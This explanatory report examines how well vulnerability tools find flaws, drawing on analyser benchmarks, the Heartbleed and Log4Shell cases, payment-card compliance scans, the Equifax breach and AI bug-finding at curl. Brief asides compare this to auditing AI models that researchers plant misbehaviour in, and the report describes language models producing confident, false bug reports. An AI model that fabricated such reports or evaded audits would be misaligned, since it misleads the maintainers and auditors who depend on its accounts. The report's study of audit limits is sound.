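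Lipp and colleagues ran five free analysers and one commercial one on 27 real programs, which had 1.15 million lines of code and 192 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue. They used several rules for deciding whether an analyser had found a flaw, and the results depended heavily on which rule they used. The loosest counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged any affected function (a named block of code) for any reason. The strictest required the tool to flag every affected function and name the right class of flaw.

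| What counts as finding a flaw | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any affected function, any reason | 47% | 30% |
| Any affected function, right class | 70% | 57% |
| Every affected function, right class | 80% | 69% |

The best single tool was the commercial one, which the researchers did not name. Infer was among the three weakest, though they had to use a 2018 version because newer ones would not run on their system. CodeQL produced no results for one group of programs after running for more than two weeks, and the researchers counted all 59 flaws in that group as missed. This may understate what CodeQL's rules can detect, but it reflects what a customer would have received.

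The analysers did worst on the kinds of flaws that the fewest of them had rules for. Two classes, covering unchecked input and errors such as infinite loops, contained 19 of the 192 flaws. Together, the six tools found 2 of those 19, counting only detections that named the right class.

Even these detection rates are probably too high. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested five free analysers on 112 known flaws in seven programs, which also made up more than half of the 2022 test. An automatic count, which treated a flaw as found when a tool reported a similar type of problem in the right function, showed that the tools found 40 flaws between them. Two researchers then spent about twenty hours each reading all 424 reports in the relevant functions and judging whether a programmer could have identified the flaw from the report. Only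 35 reports passed, and they covered 12 flaws, less than a third of the automatic count.

A tool like Flawfinder searches a program's text for risky functions and reports even safe uses of them. If it flags enough code, some of its reports will be near a real flaw by luck, and a loose scoring rule will count each of those as a detection.

In 2026 Tang and colleagues, whose 20,000 cases showed that newer CodeQL releases flag more code, both vulnerable and fixed, found the same problem. They examined some of the cases where a tool's score had fallen most within a project. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the programmers had changed to repair the flaw. The proportions may be higher in less extreme cases. Even when any finding in the right file counted as a detection, the newest CodeQL release flagged only 21% of the vulnerable cases.

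The same study found gaps in coverage that a user would be unlikely to notice. Semgrep, a free analyser, reported success on every run, but in 79% of the cases the researchers scored, its logs showed code it could not fully read or rules that timed out. In another 109 cases it scanned no files. A user who didn't read the logs would count these runs as clean. Coverity's early mistake with arrays similarly went unnoticed for months.

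Testers still need planted flaws to count every miss, and AI researchers train models with planted misbehaviour to test their auditing tools for the same reason. A list of known CVEs contains only the flaws that somebody discovered, and nobody can say how the undiscovered ones differ. The list may also make static analysers look worse than they are, because flaws they catch before release never get CVE numbers. Synthetic tests can also be hard. On the 250 small C programs in *CASTLE* (2025), every report from the tool CBMC was correct, but it found only 12% of the flaws. Planted flaws are most useful when they resemble real ones in how they work and how hard they are to reach, and when the tools' developers haven't seen them.

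### When a second tool helps

In the 2022 study, running several tools together found more flaws but added many more functions to inspect. The best combinations used five analysers and found 34 more flaws than the commercial tool alone under the loosest scoring rule, and 21 more under the strictest. They also flagged another 15% of all the functions in the test, or about 8,300. Even under the loosest rule, that is roughly 240 extra functions to inspect for each additional flaw, and some of the gain must again be luck.

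The benefit of adding a tool depends on whether it finds flaws that the others miss. On WackoPicko, the best scanner found six flaws and the other ten added only two, because all eleven failed on the same kinds of problem. On WAVSEP, different scanners were good at different categories, and Khalil calculated that together they would have found everything. *CASTLE* found that pairing two static analysers that detect the same kinds of flaw gave a lower score than using one alone, because the second added false positives but found few new flaws. Pairs with different strengths scored much higher.

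Hassler and colleagues found an even larger difference between types of tool. They also tested 13 fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes or other illegal states. The fuzzers mostly found the same flaws. The best found 37, and all 13 together found 43. By the automatic count, the static analysers found 40, only 10 of which the fuzzers also found. A developer who already used a good fuzzer would therefore have gained more from adding a static analyser than from adding twelve more fuzzers, although the hand check reduces that gain considerably.

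Fuzzers and static analysers miss flaws for different reasons. A fuzzer can only find a flaw in code that its inputs cause the program to run, so, like a crawler, it misses flaws in the parts it never reaches. In three of the seven programs, the fuzzers never ran the code that contained many of the flaws they missed. In three others, they often ran the faulty code without producing the exact conditions that trigger the flaw. One flaw appears only on 32-bit computers, so no fuzzer could have triggered it on the researchers' 64-bit machines. A static analyser doesn't need to run the code, but it needs a rule that matches the flaw. After the researchers checked the static analysers' reports by hand, they found that the two approaches together had missed more than half of the 112 flaws.

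Better rules can help a static analyser detect some of the flaws it misses. In a test on 130 CVEs, *QLCoder* (2025) found that CodeQL's standard rules detected 20%. The QLCoder tool uses a language model to write a new CodeQL rule for each known vulnerability. About half of its rules detected their flaw and raised no alarm on the repaired version of the program. CodeQL could therefore detect many of the flaws it had missed, but only with rules written after those flaws were known.

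## Heartbleed: a flaw that no tool had a rule for

In 2014, many websites encrypted their traffic with OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code. On 7 April that year, OpenSSL's developers released a fix for Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160), a flaw that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. The flaw had been in the library for two years, and *The Role of Static Analysis in Heartbleed* (Sass, 2015) reports that it affected more than half a million websites. Coverity, a tool that checks source code for flaws, had been scanning OpenSSL since 2006.

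### A length that nobody checked

OpenSSL can keep an idle connection open with heartbeat messages. One computer sends some text and its length, and the other returns the same text. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017) gives the example of a visitor who sends "bird" with the number 4 and gets "bird" back. An attacker could send "bird" with the number 500. The vulnerable server did not check the number against the text it had received, so it returned "bird" followed by the next 496 characters in its memory.

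One message could extract up to 64 kilobytes of memory, and an attacker could send any number of messages without leaving a trace in the server's logs. According to *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), that memory might contain passwords and the server's private key, which could let the attacker decrypt other people's traffic. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) links the flaw to a break-in at Community Health Systems that affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

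The heartbeat standard required software to discard any message whose stated length was too large. OpenSSL's programmers had left out that check, and adding it took only a few lines of code.

### The tools that missed it

Coverity offered OpenSSL's developers free scans, so its tool had presumably examined the faulty code many times. After Heartbleed was disclosed, Coverity's engineers ran the tool's current version on the vulnerable code and tried different settings, but found nothing. The makers of another analyser, PVS-Studio, had also checked OpenSSL. They did not know whether the version they checked already contained Heartbleed, but they were sure their tool could not detect errors of this kind.

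Other tools missed Heartbleed even after it was public. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* describes how an employee immediately downloaded the code and ran the company's analyser, CodeSonar, on it without success. *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) describes running static analysers on the vulnerable code, none of which reported the flaw. Wheeler found one exception, a free tool called CQual++. Someone at a government laboratory reported that the tool had found Heartbleed but was "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

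Neel Mehta of Google's security team discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April with a fuzzer. Fuzzers usually watch for crashes, but a server can leak memory without crashing. According to Synopsys, which later took over the team, the only sign at first was the suspicious size of the server's replies. The engineers were then developing new tests for privacy leaks and similar failures, so the fuzzer, too, needed a newly written check to find Heartbleed.

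### Following untrusted data

The static analysers should have caught Heartbleed through taint analysis, which Lippert explains in *Heartbleed and static analysis*. A source is a place where data enters the program, such as a form or a network connection. The tool marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, along with every value that depends on it. A sink is an operation where tainted data would be dangerous. The tool reports a possible flaw if the code contains a plausible path for tainted data to reach a sink.

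In SQL injection, the source might be a login form and the sink might be the code that assembles a database command. In Heartbleed, the source is the instruction that reads from the network, the sink is the instruction that copies memory, and the tainted value is the length.

Copying past the end of the data was a well-known kind of error, and Wheeler notes that many tools specifically looked for it. The tools therefore had a description of the flaw, but they could not recognise that this particular length came from outside the program.

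The sink was easy to find, because the program copies memory with a standard, named function. Tracing the length back to the network was much harder. OpenSSL reads from the network through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to run, so a tool has to work out which functions that could be. The program then stores the incoming data in a record nested inside other records, and the heartbeat code reads it from there. Coverity's engineers found this difficult to follow even by hand. CodeSonar also had trouble following it, and its default settings added to the problem by favouring speed over thoroughness.

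A tool that loses track of where data came from could treat that data as untrusted. Regehr, in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, points out that a tool could trivially flag Heartbleed by reporting a taint error on every line of code. Flagging it quickly and with few false alarms across a wide range of programs is hard. Coverity had built its business on keeping false alarms rare, and Sass attributes its failure to catch the bug to that aim and to the company's preference for fast methods.

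Miller and colleagues observe that analysers generally withhold uncertain results to limit false alarms. When a tool reports nothing, it also cannot indicate how certain that result is, so the user cannot distinguish code that the tool analysed and found safe from code that it failed to follow.

### The byte-swap rule

Andy Chou, Coverity's co-founder and chief technology officer, and one of the company's engineers looked for another way to detect the flaw. They noticed that OpenSSL swapped the bytes of the length before using it, Chou wrote in a post on the Black Duck website.

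A computer stores a number like 500 in two bytes, one for the number of 256s and one for the remainder, so 500 becomes 1 and 244. By convention, numbers travel over the internet with the 256s byte first. Most ordinary processors read the remainder byte first and would interpret the same two bytes as 62,465, so a program that receives a number from the network has to swap its bytes. Programs also swap bytes before sending numbers, and sometimes when they handle images or encrypt data, but otherwise byte swaps are fairly rare.

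Coverity's new rule treated byte-swapped numbers as tainted, so the tool could start tracking data a few lines before the faulty copy instead of following it all the way from the network. To limit false alarms, the rule flagged code only if it also joined the swapped bytes into a larger number and used that number in a sink. The engineers built the prototype in a couple of days, according to Regehr, who heard about it from Chou within days of the disclosure.

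The rule found Heartbleed and flagged a handful of other places in OpenSSL. Chou wrote of the others, "We believe (hope?) they are false positives", and said the rule had not caused an "explosion" of false alarms. The company planned to try it on more than 60 million lines of open-source code. Lippert later said that customers had received a checker for defects like Heartbleed.

GrammaTech quickly confirmed that CodeSonar could find Heartbleed in the same way, but considered the approach fragile. Programmers can write a byte swap in perhaps a dozen ways, and they don't need one on a processor that stores the most significant byte first. Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* illustrates this problem with a version of the rule built for a free analyser in about a day. The checker looked for the standard byte-swapping functions, but OpenSSL had its own version of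 them, so the checker worked only after a change to OpenSSL's code.

GrammaTech preferred to trace data from the network, and had begun writing a checker for this before Heartbleed became public. After its engineers improved how CodeSonar propagated taint and adjusted the settings, the tool detected the flaw, first in a selected part of OpenSSL and then in the whole library. The company still described the work as experimental. Testing selected code is also much easier than finding the flaw would have been in 2013, when nobody knew which part to select.

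### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log, a running record of events such as logins and errors. In July 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that looked up extra information while writing the log. If a message contained an address in a special format, Log4j would contact that address and could load and run code from it. Programs often log text that strangers send them, including the name of a visitor's browser. An attacker who put such an address in that text could take over the server.

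The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government had set up to study major incidents, published its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* in 2022. According to the review, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw now known as Log4Shell on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and Log4j's developers released a repaired version the next day.

Graham-Cumming and Martinho's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion* reports that the internet company Cloudflare recorded three attempts to exploit the flaw on 1 December. The Board describes activity from that date as consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, and found no evidence of other use before the disclosure. Cloudflare saw the next attempt nine minutes after a tweet made the flaw public. By 12 December it was blocking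 an average of about 27,000 requests a minute.

The network scanner Nessus had a rule for Log4Shell on 10 December, according to InfosecMatter's *Apache Log4j Message Lookup Substitution RCE (Log4Shell) (Direct Check)*. Tenable, which makes Nessus, explains that the scanner sends a harmless version of the attack and checks whether the target acts on it, for example by contacting the scanner. Firewalls could interfere with this, and on 11 December Tenable added a second check for restricted networks and cloud-based scanners (Tenable, 2021).

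| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw enters the software's public version or code | March 2012 | July 2013 |
| First known discovery or report | 21 March 2014 | 24 November 2021 |
| First known attempt to exploit it | 8 April 2014 | 1 December 2021 |
| Public disclosure | 7 April 2014 | 9 December 2021 |
| First rule | Prototype within days of disclosure | 10 December 2021 |

People wrote rules within days of learning about the flaws, but by then one flaw had gone unnoticed for two years and the other for more than eight. Writing rules faster would therefore have removed only a small part of the total delay, although attacks were most frequent during that part.

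### Two reasons for a miss

Heartbleed was a known kind of flaw in code too complex for the tools to analyse. To catch such flaws, vendors can give the analysis more time or add a clue such as the byte swap, and programmers can simplify their code, as Wheeler recommends. Miller and colleagues proposed that tools should also score each region of a program by how hard it is to analyse. They thought that commercial analysers already had much of the necessary information, but that vendors had little reason to advertise where their products relied on guesses.

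Log4Shell is closer to a kind of flaw that nobody had described, although part of the attack was already known. Speakers at a security conference in 2016 had shown how attackers could run code through the Java lookup service that Log4j used, and other researchers published related attacks in 2015, 2017 and 2019. But nobody had publicly pointed out that a logging library would perform these lookups on text it was only supposed to record. To find this by taint analysis, a tool would have needed a rule that treated writing to a log as a way to run code. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw. The Board concluded that a reviewer with enough experience of the lookup service could have caught it.

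More computing time does not help a tool find a flaw it has no description of. Tests with planted flaws cannot reveal this gap either, because testers can plant only flaws they have thought of, even if they hide them in tangled code. The same limit applies to misbehaviour that researchers plant in AI models.

A tool can partly make up for a missing rule by checking for the harm a mistake causes instead of the mistake itself. *Information leakage analysis of complex C code and its application to OpenSSL*, by Malacaria, Tautschnig and DiStefano, compares two runs of a function that differ only in the secrets stored in memory. If an attacker could see any difference in the output, the function leaks, whatever the cause. Someone still has to label what is secret and what an attacker can see, and the researchers worked out their labels from the two functions that contained Heartbleed. A rule about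 leaks also wouldn't cover Log4Shell, which let attackers run their own code.

### Whether a later rule protects other programs

Vendors can reply that a rule written after one disaster also protects other programs. GrammaTech admitted that critics might see such a rule as shutting the barn door too late, but argued that there were almost certainly "plenty of horses left in the barn". Chou wrote that the byte-swap rule applied to all programs that swap bytes, not just OpenSSL.

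This supports writing the rules more than it supports trusting a clean result. The byte-swap rule can find similar flaws elsewhere, but only if the programmers wrote the swap in a form the tool recognises. Nessus's rules for Log4Shell were much narrower. They checked for Log4j and its known flaw, so they could not have found the same design mistake in a different library.

Even for Log4j, the first rules were soon out of date. Some flagged only versions older than 2.15.0, the first repaired release. On 14 December the catalogue of known flaws gained an entry for another Log4j flaw. It also let attackers run code, and the developers fixed it only in version 2.16.0. A company that had upgraded to 2.15.0 passed those checks but still had a serious flaw.

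A scanner also has to find the vulnerable copy. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, often without the end users knowing. On 22 December, Tenable (2021) extended its search to every Java archive (a package of program files) that might contain the library. Its scanner still didn't open archives inside other archives, because that could take too much time and computing power. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

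## Payment card scans and the Equifax breach

Many online shops run vulnerability scans because their bank expects a pass. In 2006 the five major card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, formed the PCI Security Standards Council. It maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. A shop has to show its bank that it complies to keep the account through which it receives card payments. The scan is therefore used both to find the shop's flaws and to provide evidence that no serious ones remain. A shop that cares mainly about the evidence has little reason to want a thorough search.

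### How a shop passes

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes three kinds of check. Every shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security, and an approved scanning vendor scans its systems from outside every three months. On-site audits, in which an assessor inspects the company's systems and interviews its staff, generally apply only to businesses with more than a million card transactions a year. Most online shops handle far fewer, so their banks rely on the questionnaire and the scan.

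The longest questionnaire for shops has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them. For most of the others, the bank has to trust a small shop's answers. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying, although a card company may fine a shop if a breach later reveals the lie.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares this black-box scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. The guide tells shops to contact several vendors and "select a suitable program". A shop passes if the vendor's report contains no flaws ranked medium or high (4 or more on a ten-point severity scale). Some flaws, such as a database that anyone on the internet can reach, should fail the shop automatically. A shop that fails fixes the reported flaws and repeats the scan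 until it passes.

Before approving a vendor, the Council charges a fee and runs the vendor's scanner on a practice system. In April 2019, its list contained 97 approved companies.

### A test shop with 35 flaws

To test how reliable a pass was, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop from OpenCart, a free program that real merchants use, and planted 35 flaws in it. Six concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers, which no outside scan can detect. The scanners were supposed to detect the other 29, and the Council's guidelines required a shop to fix 26 of those before passing.

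The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services as ordinary customers. They fixed only what each service required and ordered new scans until the shop passed, imitating a merchant who wants a certificate for the least possible work. Four of the services were on the Council's list of approved vendors. The other two, Scanner3 and Scanner6, were not on the list but sold scans for the same purpose.

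| Service | Price per year | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws fixed before passing | Flaws left after passing | Left although the service had reported them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner2 | $2,190 | 21 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner5 | $250 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner1 | $2,995 | 17 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner4 | $495 | 17 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner6 | $236 | 16 | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner3 | $804 | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

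(Fixed and remaining flaws mostly add up to 28 because the paper usually leaves a firewall flaw out of the last two counts.)

All six services certified a shop that should have failed. The paper's abstract says that none of them fully complied with the guidelines, while its conclusion says that five did not. The table of results explains the difference. Five services passed the shop despite mandatory flaws that they had reported themselves. Scanner2 applied the pass mark correctly, requiring a repair for every serious flaw it found, but it missed eight flaws. One of these, a default password, disappeared when the researchers made another repair. The other seven, all mandatory, were still there when the shop passed.

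All six scanning services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure. Only Scanner2 and Scanner5 treated it that way. The others listed it as low-severity or as information, and a low-severity flaw does not prevent a pass. A vendor can therefore make its scan easier to pass without removing any rules from its scanner, by rating the flaws it finds as less severe.

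The services also missed flaws. None reported that the shop let customers log in over an unencrypted connection, and none found the planted SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws. They had apparently tried, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers also ran four general website scanners, which did little better. Of the seven flaws that Scanner2 had left in place, the two commercial scanners found none, and the free tools w3af and ZAP found one each. Careless vendors were therefore only part of the problem. Black-box scanners in general are bad at finding such flaws, as the tests on WackoPicko had shown nine years earlier.

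Scanner2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist. When a customer changed currency, the shop saved the page's address in a hidden field. Scanner2 added different test values to the address, got different text back, and treated this as proof that its input had reached the database. The researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.

Buyers could infer little about a scanner's quality from its price. Scanner4 used Scanner1's technology and gave identical results for a sixth of the price, while the cheapest approved service required more repairs than the most expensive one. The researchers kept all the names secret because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results, so buyers could not look up how a particular scanner had performed.

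Six services are too few to show how common lax scanning was, or whether approved vendors do better than unapproved ones. But all four approved vendors had passed the Council's test. Rahaman and colleagues warn that vendors can gradually learn a fixed test and pass it without scanning thoroughly. When they shared their findings in May 2019, a Council member told them that preventing this was a priority and that the Council kept changing its practice systems to do so.

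### Real shops

The researchers next tested 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They could not attack live shops the way the scanning services had attacked their test shop, so they wrote a tool that checked for 17 of the 29 flaws with a few harmless requests. It found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites. On 86% it found at least one flaw that should have disqualified the shop, and on 43% it found two or more.

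One flaw accounted for much of this. On 63% of the sites, the home page loaded scripts from other companies without checking whether anybody had altered them. An attacker could use such a script to steal card details as customers typed them, but would first have to gain control of it and change it. Other flaws were rarer but more immediately dangerous. 14% of the sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5% left a database port open to the internet. Open database ports were much more common on small sites. They appeared on 27 of the 105 shops from the bottom of a popularity ranking and none of the 288 from the top.

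False positives probably did not inflate these figures. Rahaman and colleagues checked the results for 100 of the sites by hand and found only one false report, on a site whose outside script came from another domain of the same organisation. It is less certain that the shops had passed a scan, because they inferred this from the banks' requirements and did not see any certificates. Some shops may have sent their banks nothing, or a report that nobody read. In either case the system had still let a flawed shop keep trading, but the fault would lie with the banks rather than the scanners.

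### Finding an easier vendor

People in the business had complained about lenient scans long before anyone measured them. Jeremiah Grossman founded WhiteHat Security, one of 135 approved scanning vendors in 2007. He told Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, that some customers had wanted to argue about the severity of their flaws because they needed to pass. "We sent them to another vendor we thought would pass them more easily," he said. He did not want to be the one who had missed a flaw if someone later hacked the customer.

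Grossman blamed the incentives, since the shop chooses and pays the vendor and wants it to find as little as possible. He knew of no penalty for the vendor if thieves later robbed a shop it had passed. Rich Mogull, an independent security consultant, reported that companies openly told vendors they would go elsewhere if the scan was too tough. He also objected that vendors could sell products to repair the flaws they found. Those sales might encourage vendors to report more flaws, but only if doing so didn't drive customers away.

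Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, replied that vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools. He also said the Council did not investigate breaches and had no intention of investigating the assessors who had certified the victims. By 2019 the Council was more active, and told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warned vendors or removed them from its list after customer feedback. Such feedback should expose vendors that annoy their customers, but it is less likely to expose one that passes everybody, because a shop that wanted an easy pass has no reason to complain.

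Grossman sold a more thorough kind of scan, so he had a commercial interest in this criticism. His story is still unusually good evidence because he was describing something his own company had done, but it doesn't show how many shops behaved this way. In the 2019 test, the number of repairs a shop needed to pass ranged from 3 to 21 depending on the service, so a shop looking for an easy pass could have found one. Governments that require AI audits also have to decide whether developers may choose their own auditors.

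### Clean reviews before breaches

Human assessors review large companies in addition to the scans, and their reviews had similar problems. The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) examines the record of Trustwave, the largest firm of assessors. In September 2013 Trustwave found the retailer Target compliant. Weeks later, thieves began using malicious software on Target's networks to copy customers' data, and they took the details of about 40 million cards.

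Trustwave had also approved Heartland Payment Systems, one of the largest American payment processors, in April 2008. Thieves took nearly 130 million records from about June. Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, said that the assessors had overlooked one of its data centres and certified the company anyway. In July 2008 Trustwave passed another processor, RBS WorldPay, and criminals broke in about three months later.

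The newspaper counted at least six such companies besides Target. Trustwave had performed thousands of audits, most with no known trouble afterwards, and as the largest assessor it would have approved many of the victims even if its work were excellent. A fair comparison would need the breach rates of other assessors' clients, but Visa and MasterCard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret. More telling evidence comes from a former Trustwave assessor, who said he completed about one audit a week, routinely saw errors, and could have earned a bonus of $30,000 to $50,000 a year by producing as many reports as possible. Trustwave declined to comment.

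Even Carr, who had good reason to blame Trustwave, did not think a correct assessment would have prevented the breach at Heartland.

### Were the victims compliant?

Defenders of the standard argue that these companies had not really complied with it. Verizon investigated nearly 300 payment card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and none of the victims was fully compliant at the time, according to its *2017 Payment Security Report*.

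However, this may be true by construction. Investigators who arrive after a breach know that something failed and keep looking until they find it. Full compliance requires every applicable control to be in place, so a single lapse is enough to reverse the verdict. After its breach, Target told investors that it expected assessors to find it noncompliant, even though it had passed its review, because that almost always happens to breached companies.

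The Council had already made the same argument in 2007 about CardSystems, a payment processor that had exposed data on 40 million cardholders. CardSystems said it had passed an audit and received Visa's approval. The Council's spokesperson answered that the company had stored data from the cards' magnetic stripes, which the standard forbids, and that no compliant organisation had ever suffered a breach. If every breach counts as proof of noncompliance, no breach could refute that second claim. But the verdict on CardSystems rested on more than hindsight, because the company had broken a specific rule, and the thieves could not have stolen the data if the company had not kept it.

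Among the companies Verizon assessed for compliance, 11% complied fully in 2012, rising to 55% in 2016. By a rough estimate, if thieves had struck compliant and noncompliant companies equally often, about 30 of the nearly 300 victims would have been compliant even at the 2012 rate. There were none, which chance cannot explain. Of the breached companies, 80% broke the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23% of those Verizon assessed in 2016.

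Differences this large suggest that compliance, or whatever goes along with it, offers some protection, but they can't show how much. Investigators may have looked harder after a breach, and the victims may have been smaller or poorer companies than the ones that paid Verizon for an assessment. To separate these explanations, assessors would have to examine breached and unbreached companies by the same method, without knowing which was which.

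Verizon's finding supports the standard much more than the certificate. If Target was not compliant in late 2013, either Trustwave had passed a company that should have failed, or Target had stopped complying within weeks. Neither would reassure a bank that had relied on the review. Verizon warns that passing means only that the assessors found no evidence of noncompliance during a visit that typically lasts a week or two. Nearly half the companies that passed were no longer fully compliant within a year.

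Quarterly scans go out of date too. According to figures in the Council's guide, attackers exploited a quarter of 2023's high-risk flaws on the day they became public, and another half within 19 days. A shop could pass a scan in January, become vulnerable in February and not be due another scan until April.

### What compulsory scans fixed

The scans nevertheless made shops safer in some ways. In the 2019 test, even a customer doing only the minimum had to fix between 3 and 21 flaws. Five of the six services made the researchers remove a default database password that would have let anyone in. The sixth, Scanner5, made them close the database to the internet, which dealt with the same problem.

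Comparing the test shop with the real ones gives a hint that the same thing happened in practice.

| Flaw | Services that required a fix, of 6 | Real shops with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors can list the files in the site's folders | 6 | 0% |
| A diagnostic function that can leak login details is switched on | 6 | 4% |
| The site's encryption certificate has expired | 5 | 1% |
| The database port is open to the internet | 2 | 5% |
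| The server reveals its software version | 1 | 21% |
| Nothing checks scripts from other companies | 1 | 63% |
| Visitors can use an unencrypted connection | 0 | 14% |

The flaws that nearly every service required merchants to fix were rare in real shops, while few services required fixes for most of the common flaws. This pattern would be expected if merchants fixed little beyond what they had to. It is weak evidence, though, because some flaws would be rare even without scans. For example, browsers warn customers away from shops with expired certificates. The pattern also has an exception, as 23% of the shops lacked certain protective settings that at least two of the services required.

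Compulsory scans can also help a company's security staff. Grossman said his customers' technical staff often asked him for leverage because they wanted to fix flaws and their managers did not. A failed scan gives them that leverage when it threatens the company's ability to take cards. Despite his complaints, Mogull thought the standard was improving security. He had seen large retailers encrypt data from their tills for the first time.

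Verizon's rising compliance figures suggest the same, but among companies that failed, the average share of missing controls grew from 12.4% in 2015 to 13.0% in 2016. Thefts matter more than compliance, and none of these figures shows whether compulsory scans reduced thefts from the shops that had to run them. The latest version of the standard extends compulsory scans to shops that leave the payment itself to another company, so researchers could test this by comparing thefts from those shops before and after the change.

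### Equifax

In 2017 Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records on hundreds of millions of people, scanned its systems for one flaw that it knew to be dangerous. A clean result would not have earned anyone a certificate. The scans found nothing, and attackers took personal information on about 148 million people.

After a 14-month investigation, Republican majority staff on the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable", according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). A Senate subcommittee's staff also faulted Equifax in their report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*. IT World Canada's *Congress report* retells the House investigators' account in detail.

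On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, free software for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw in it. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day. On 9 March the company's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told anyone who used Struts to install the fix within 48 hours. The same day they scanned the company's systems for vulnerable copies and found none.

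Equifax had a vulnerable copy of Struts on an old server in Georgia, part of a website where people could dispute errors in their credit records. The scan missed it because it searched the server's top-level folder, and Struts was in a folder below. Attackers entered through the flaw on 13 March. Two days later, Equifax ran an updated commercial scanner twice on 958 internet-facing systems and again found nothing.

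Searching the wrong folder explains only why the first scan missed the flaw. The later scans missed it either because the dispute website was not among the 958 systems or because the scanner did not recognise the flaw there.

Better records would have helped in either case. The security and technology departments kept separate lists of the company's software, and both lists were incomplete. Equifax didn't learn that the dispute website used Struts until after it suspected something was wrong. If the company had known this in March, somebody could have checked that server by hand and would have known that a clean scan was wrong. Company policy also required every application to have owners responsible for it, but officials told investigators that nobody had been assigned to this one. An internal audit in 2015 had already warned that Equifax relied on an "honour system" for installing repairs.

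Equifax also tried to catch attacks in progress. On 14 March, a week after the disclosure, its staff wrote and installed a signature to detect attacks on Struts in network traffic. But traffic to the dispute website was encrypted, and the device that decrypted it for inspection needed a valid certificate. Its certificate had expired on 31 January 2016, according to the House investigators. By default, the device let traffic through uninspected when its certificate expired, so the website kept working and nothing called attention to the gap.

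The attackers then used unencrypted passwords they had found in a shared file to search 48 databases unrelated to credit disputes. Equifax installed new certificates on 29 July, more than four months after the attackers first got in, and its staff noticed a suspicious request almost immediately.

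## Language models as bug finders, 2024 to 2026

Equifax's scanners searched for a flaw that the developers of Struts had already announced. Language models can read code without a separate rule for each kind of flaw, and since 2024 researchers have used them to look for unknown flaws. At first, many open-source projects mainly noticed the false reports. By 2026 most reports described real problems, and the projects' maintainers struggled to keep up with them.

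### How curl's bounty ended

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads it. Like many projects, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid strangers for reporting security flaws.

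Language models made such reports very easy to write. A model could produce a long, confident description of a flaw that didn't exist, and someone on curl's small security team then had to check it against the code. Stenberg called these reports "AI slop". He tried several ways to stop them, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

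According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, curl received seven bug reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, bringing the total for the year so far to 20. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

curl's team had never expected most reports to be right. In 2024, before the flood, it confirmed a vulnerability in about 15% or 16% of them. The slop pushed that share down while the number of reports more than doubled. Coverity's customers could at least stop using a tool after too many false alarms. curl's maintainers could not switch off tools that strangers were running, and if they ignored the reports, they would also ignore the few real flaws among them.

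### The reports become accurate

The first good reports arrived while the slop was still getting worse. In August 2025, curl received one from Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, called it the first report to curl in which AI seemed to have found a real security problem.

In September a researcher, Joshua Rogers, reported another real flaw, then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems. He had found them mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The list surprised curl's maintainers, who already ran Coverity, CodeSonar, CodeQL and several other tools on the code continuously and dealt with every warning. They made about 50 fixes from it. Much of the rest was too minor to bother with or a matter of opinion, and very few reports were completely false. Rogers later sent lists of 47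 and 158 more. *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026), a post by the analyser's vendor, reports nearly 170 fixes from his work, or about two for every five items he sent.

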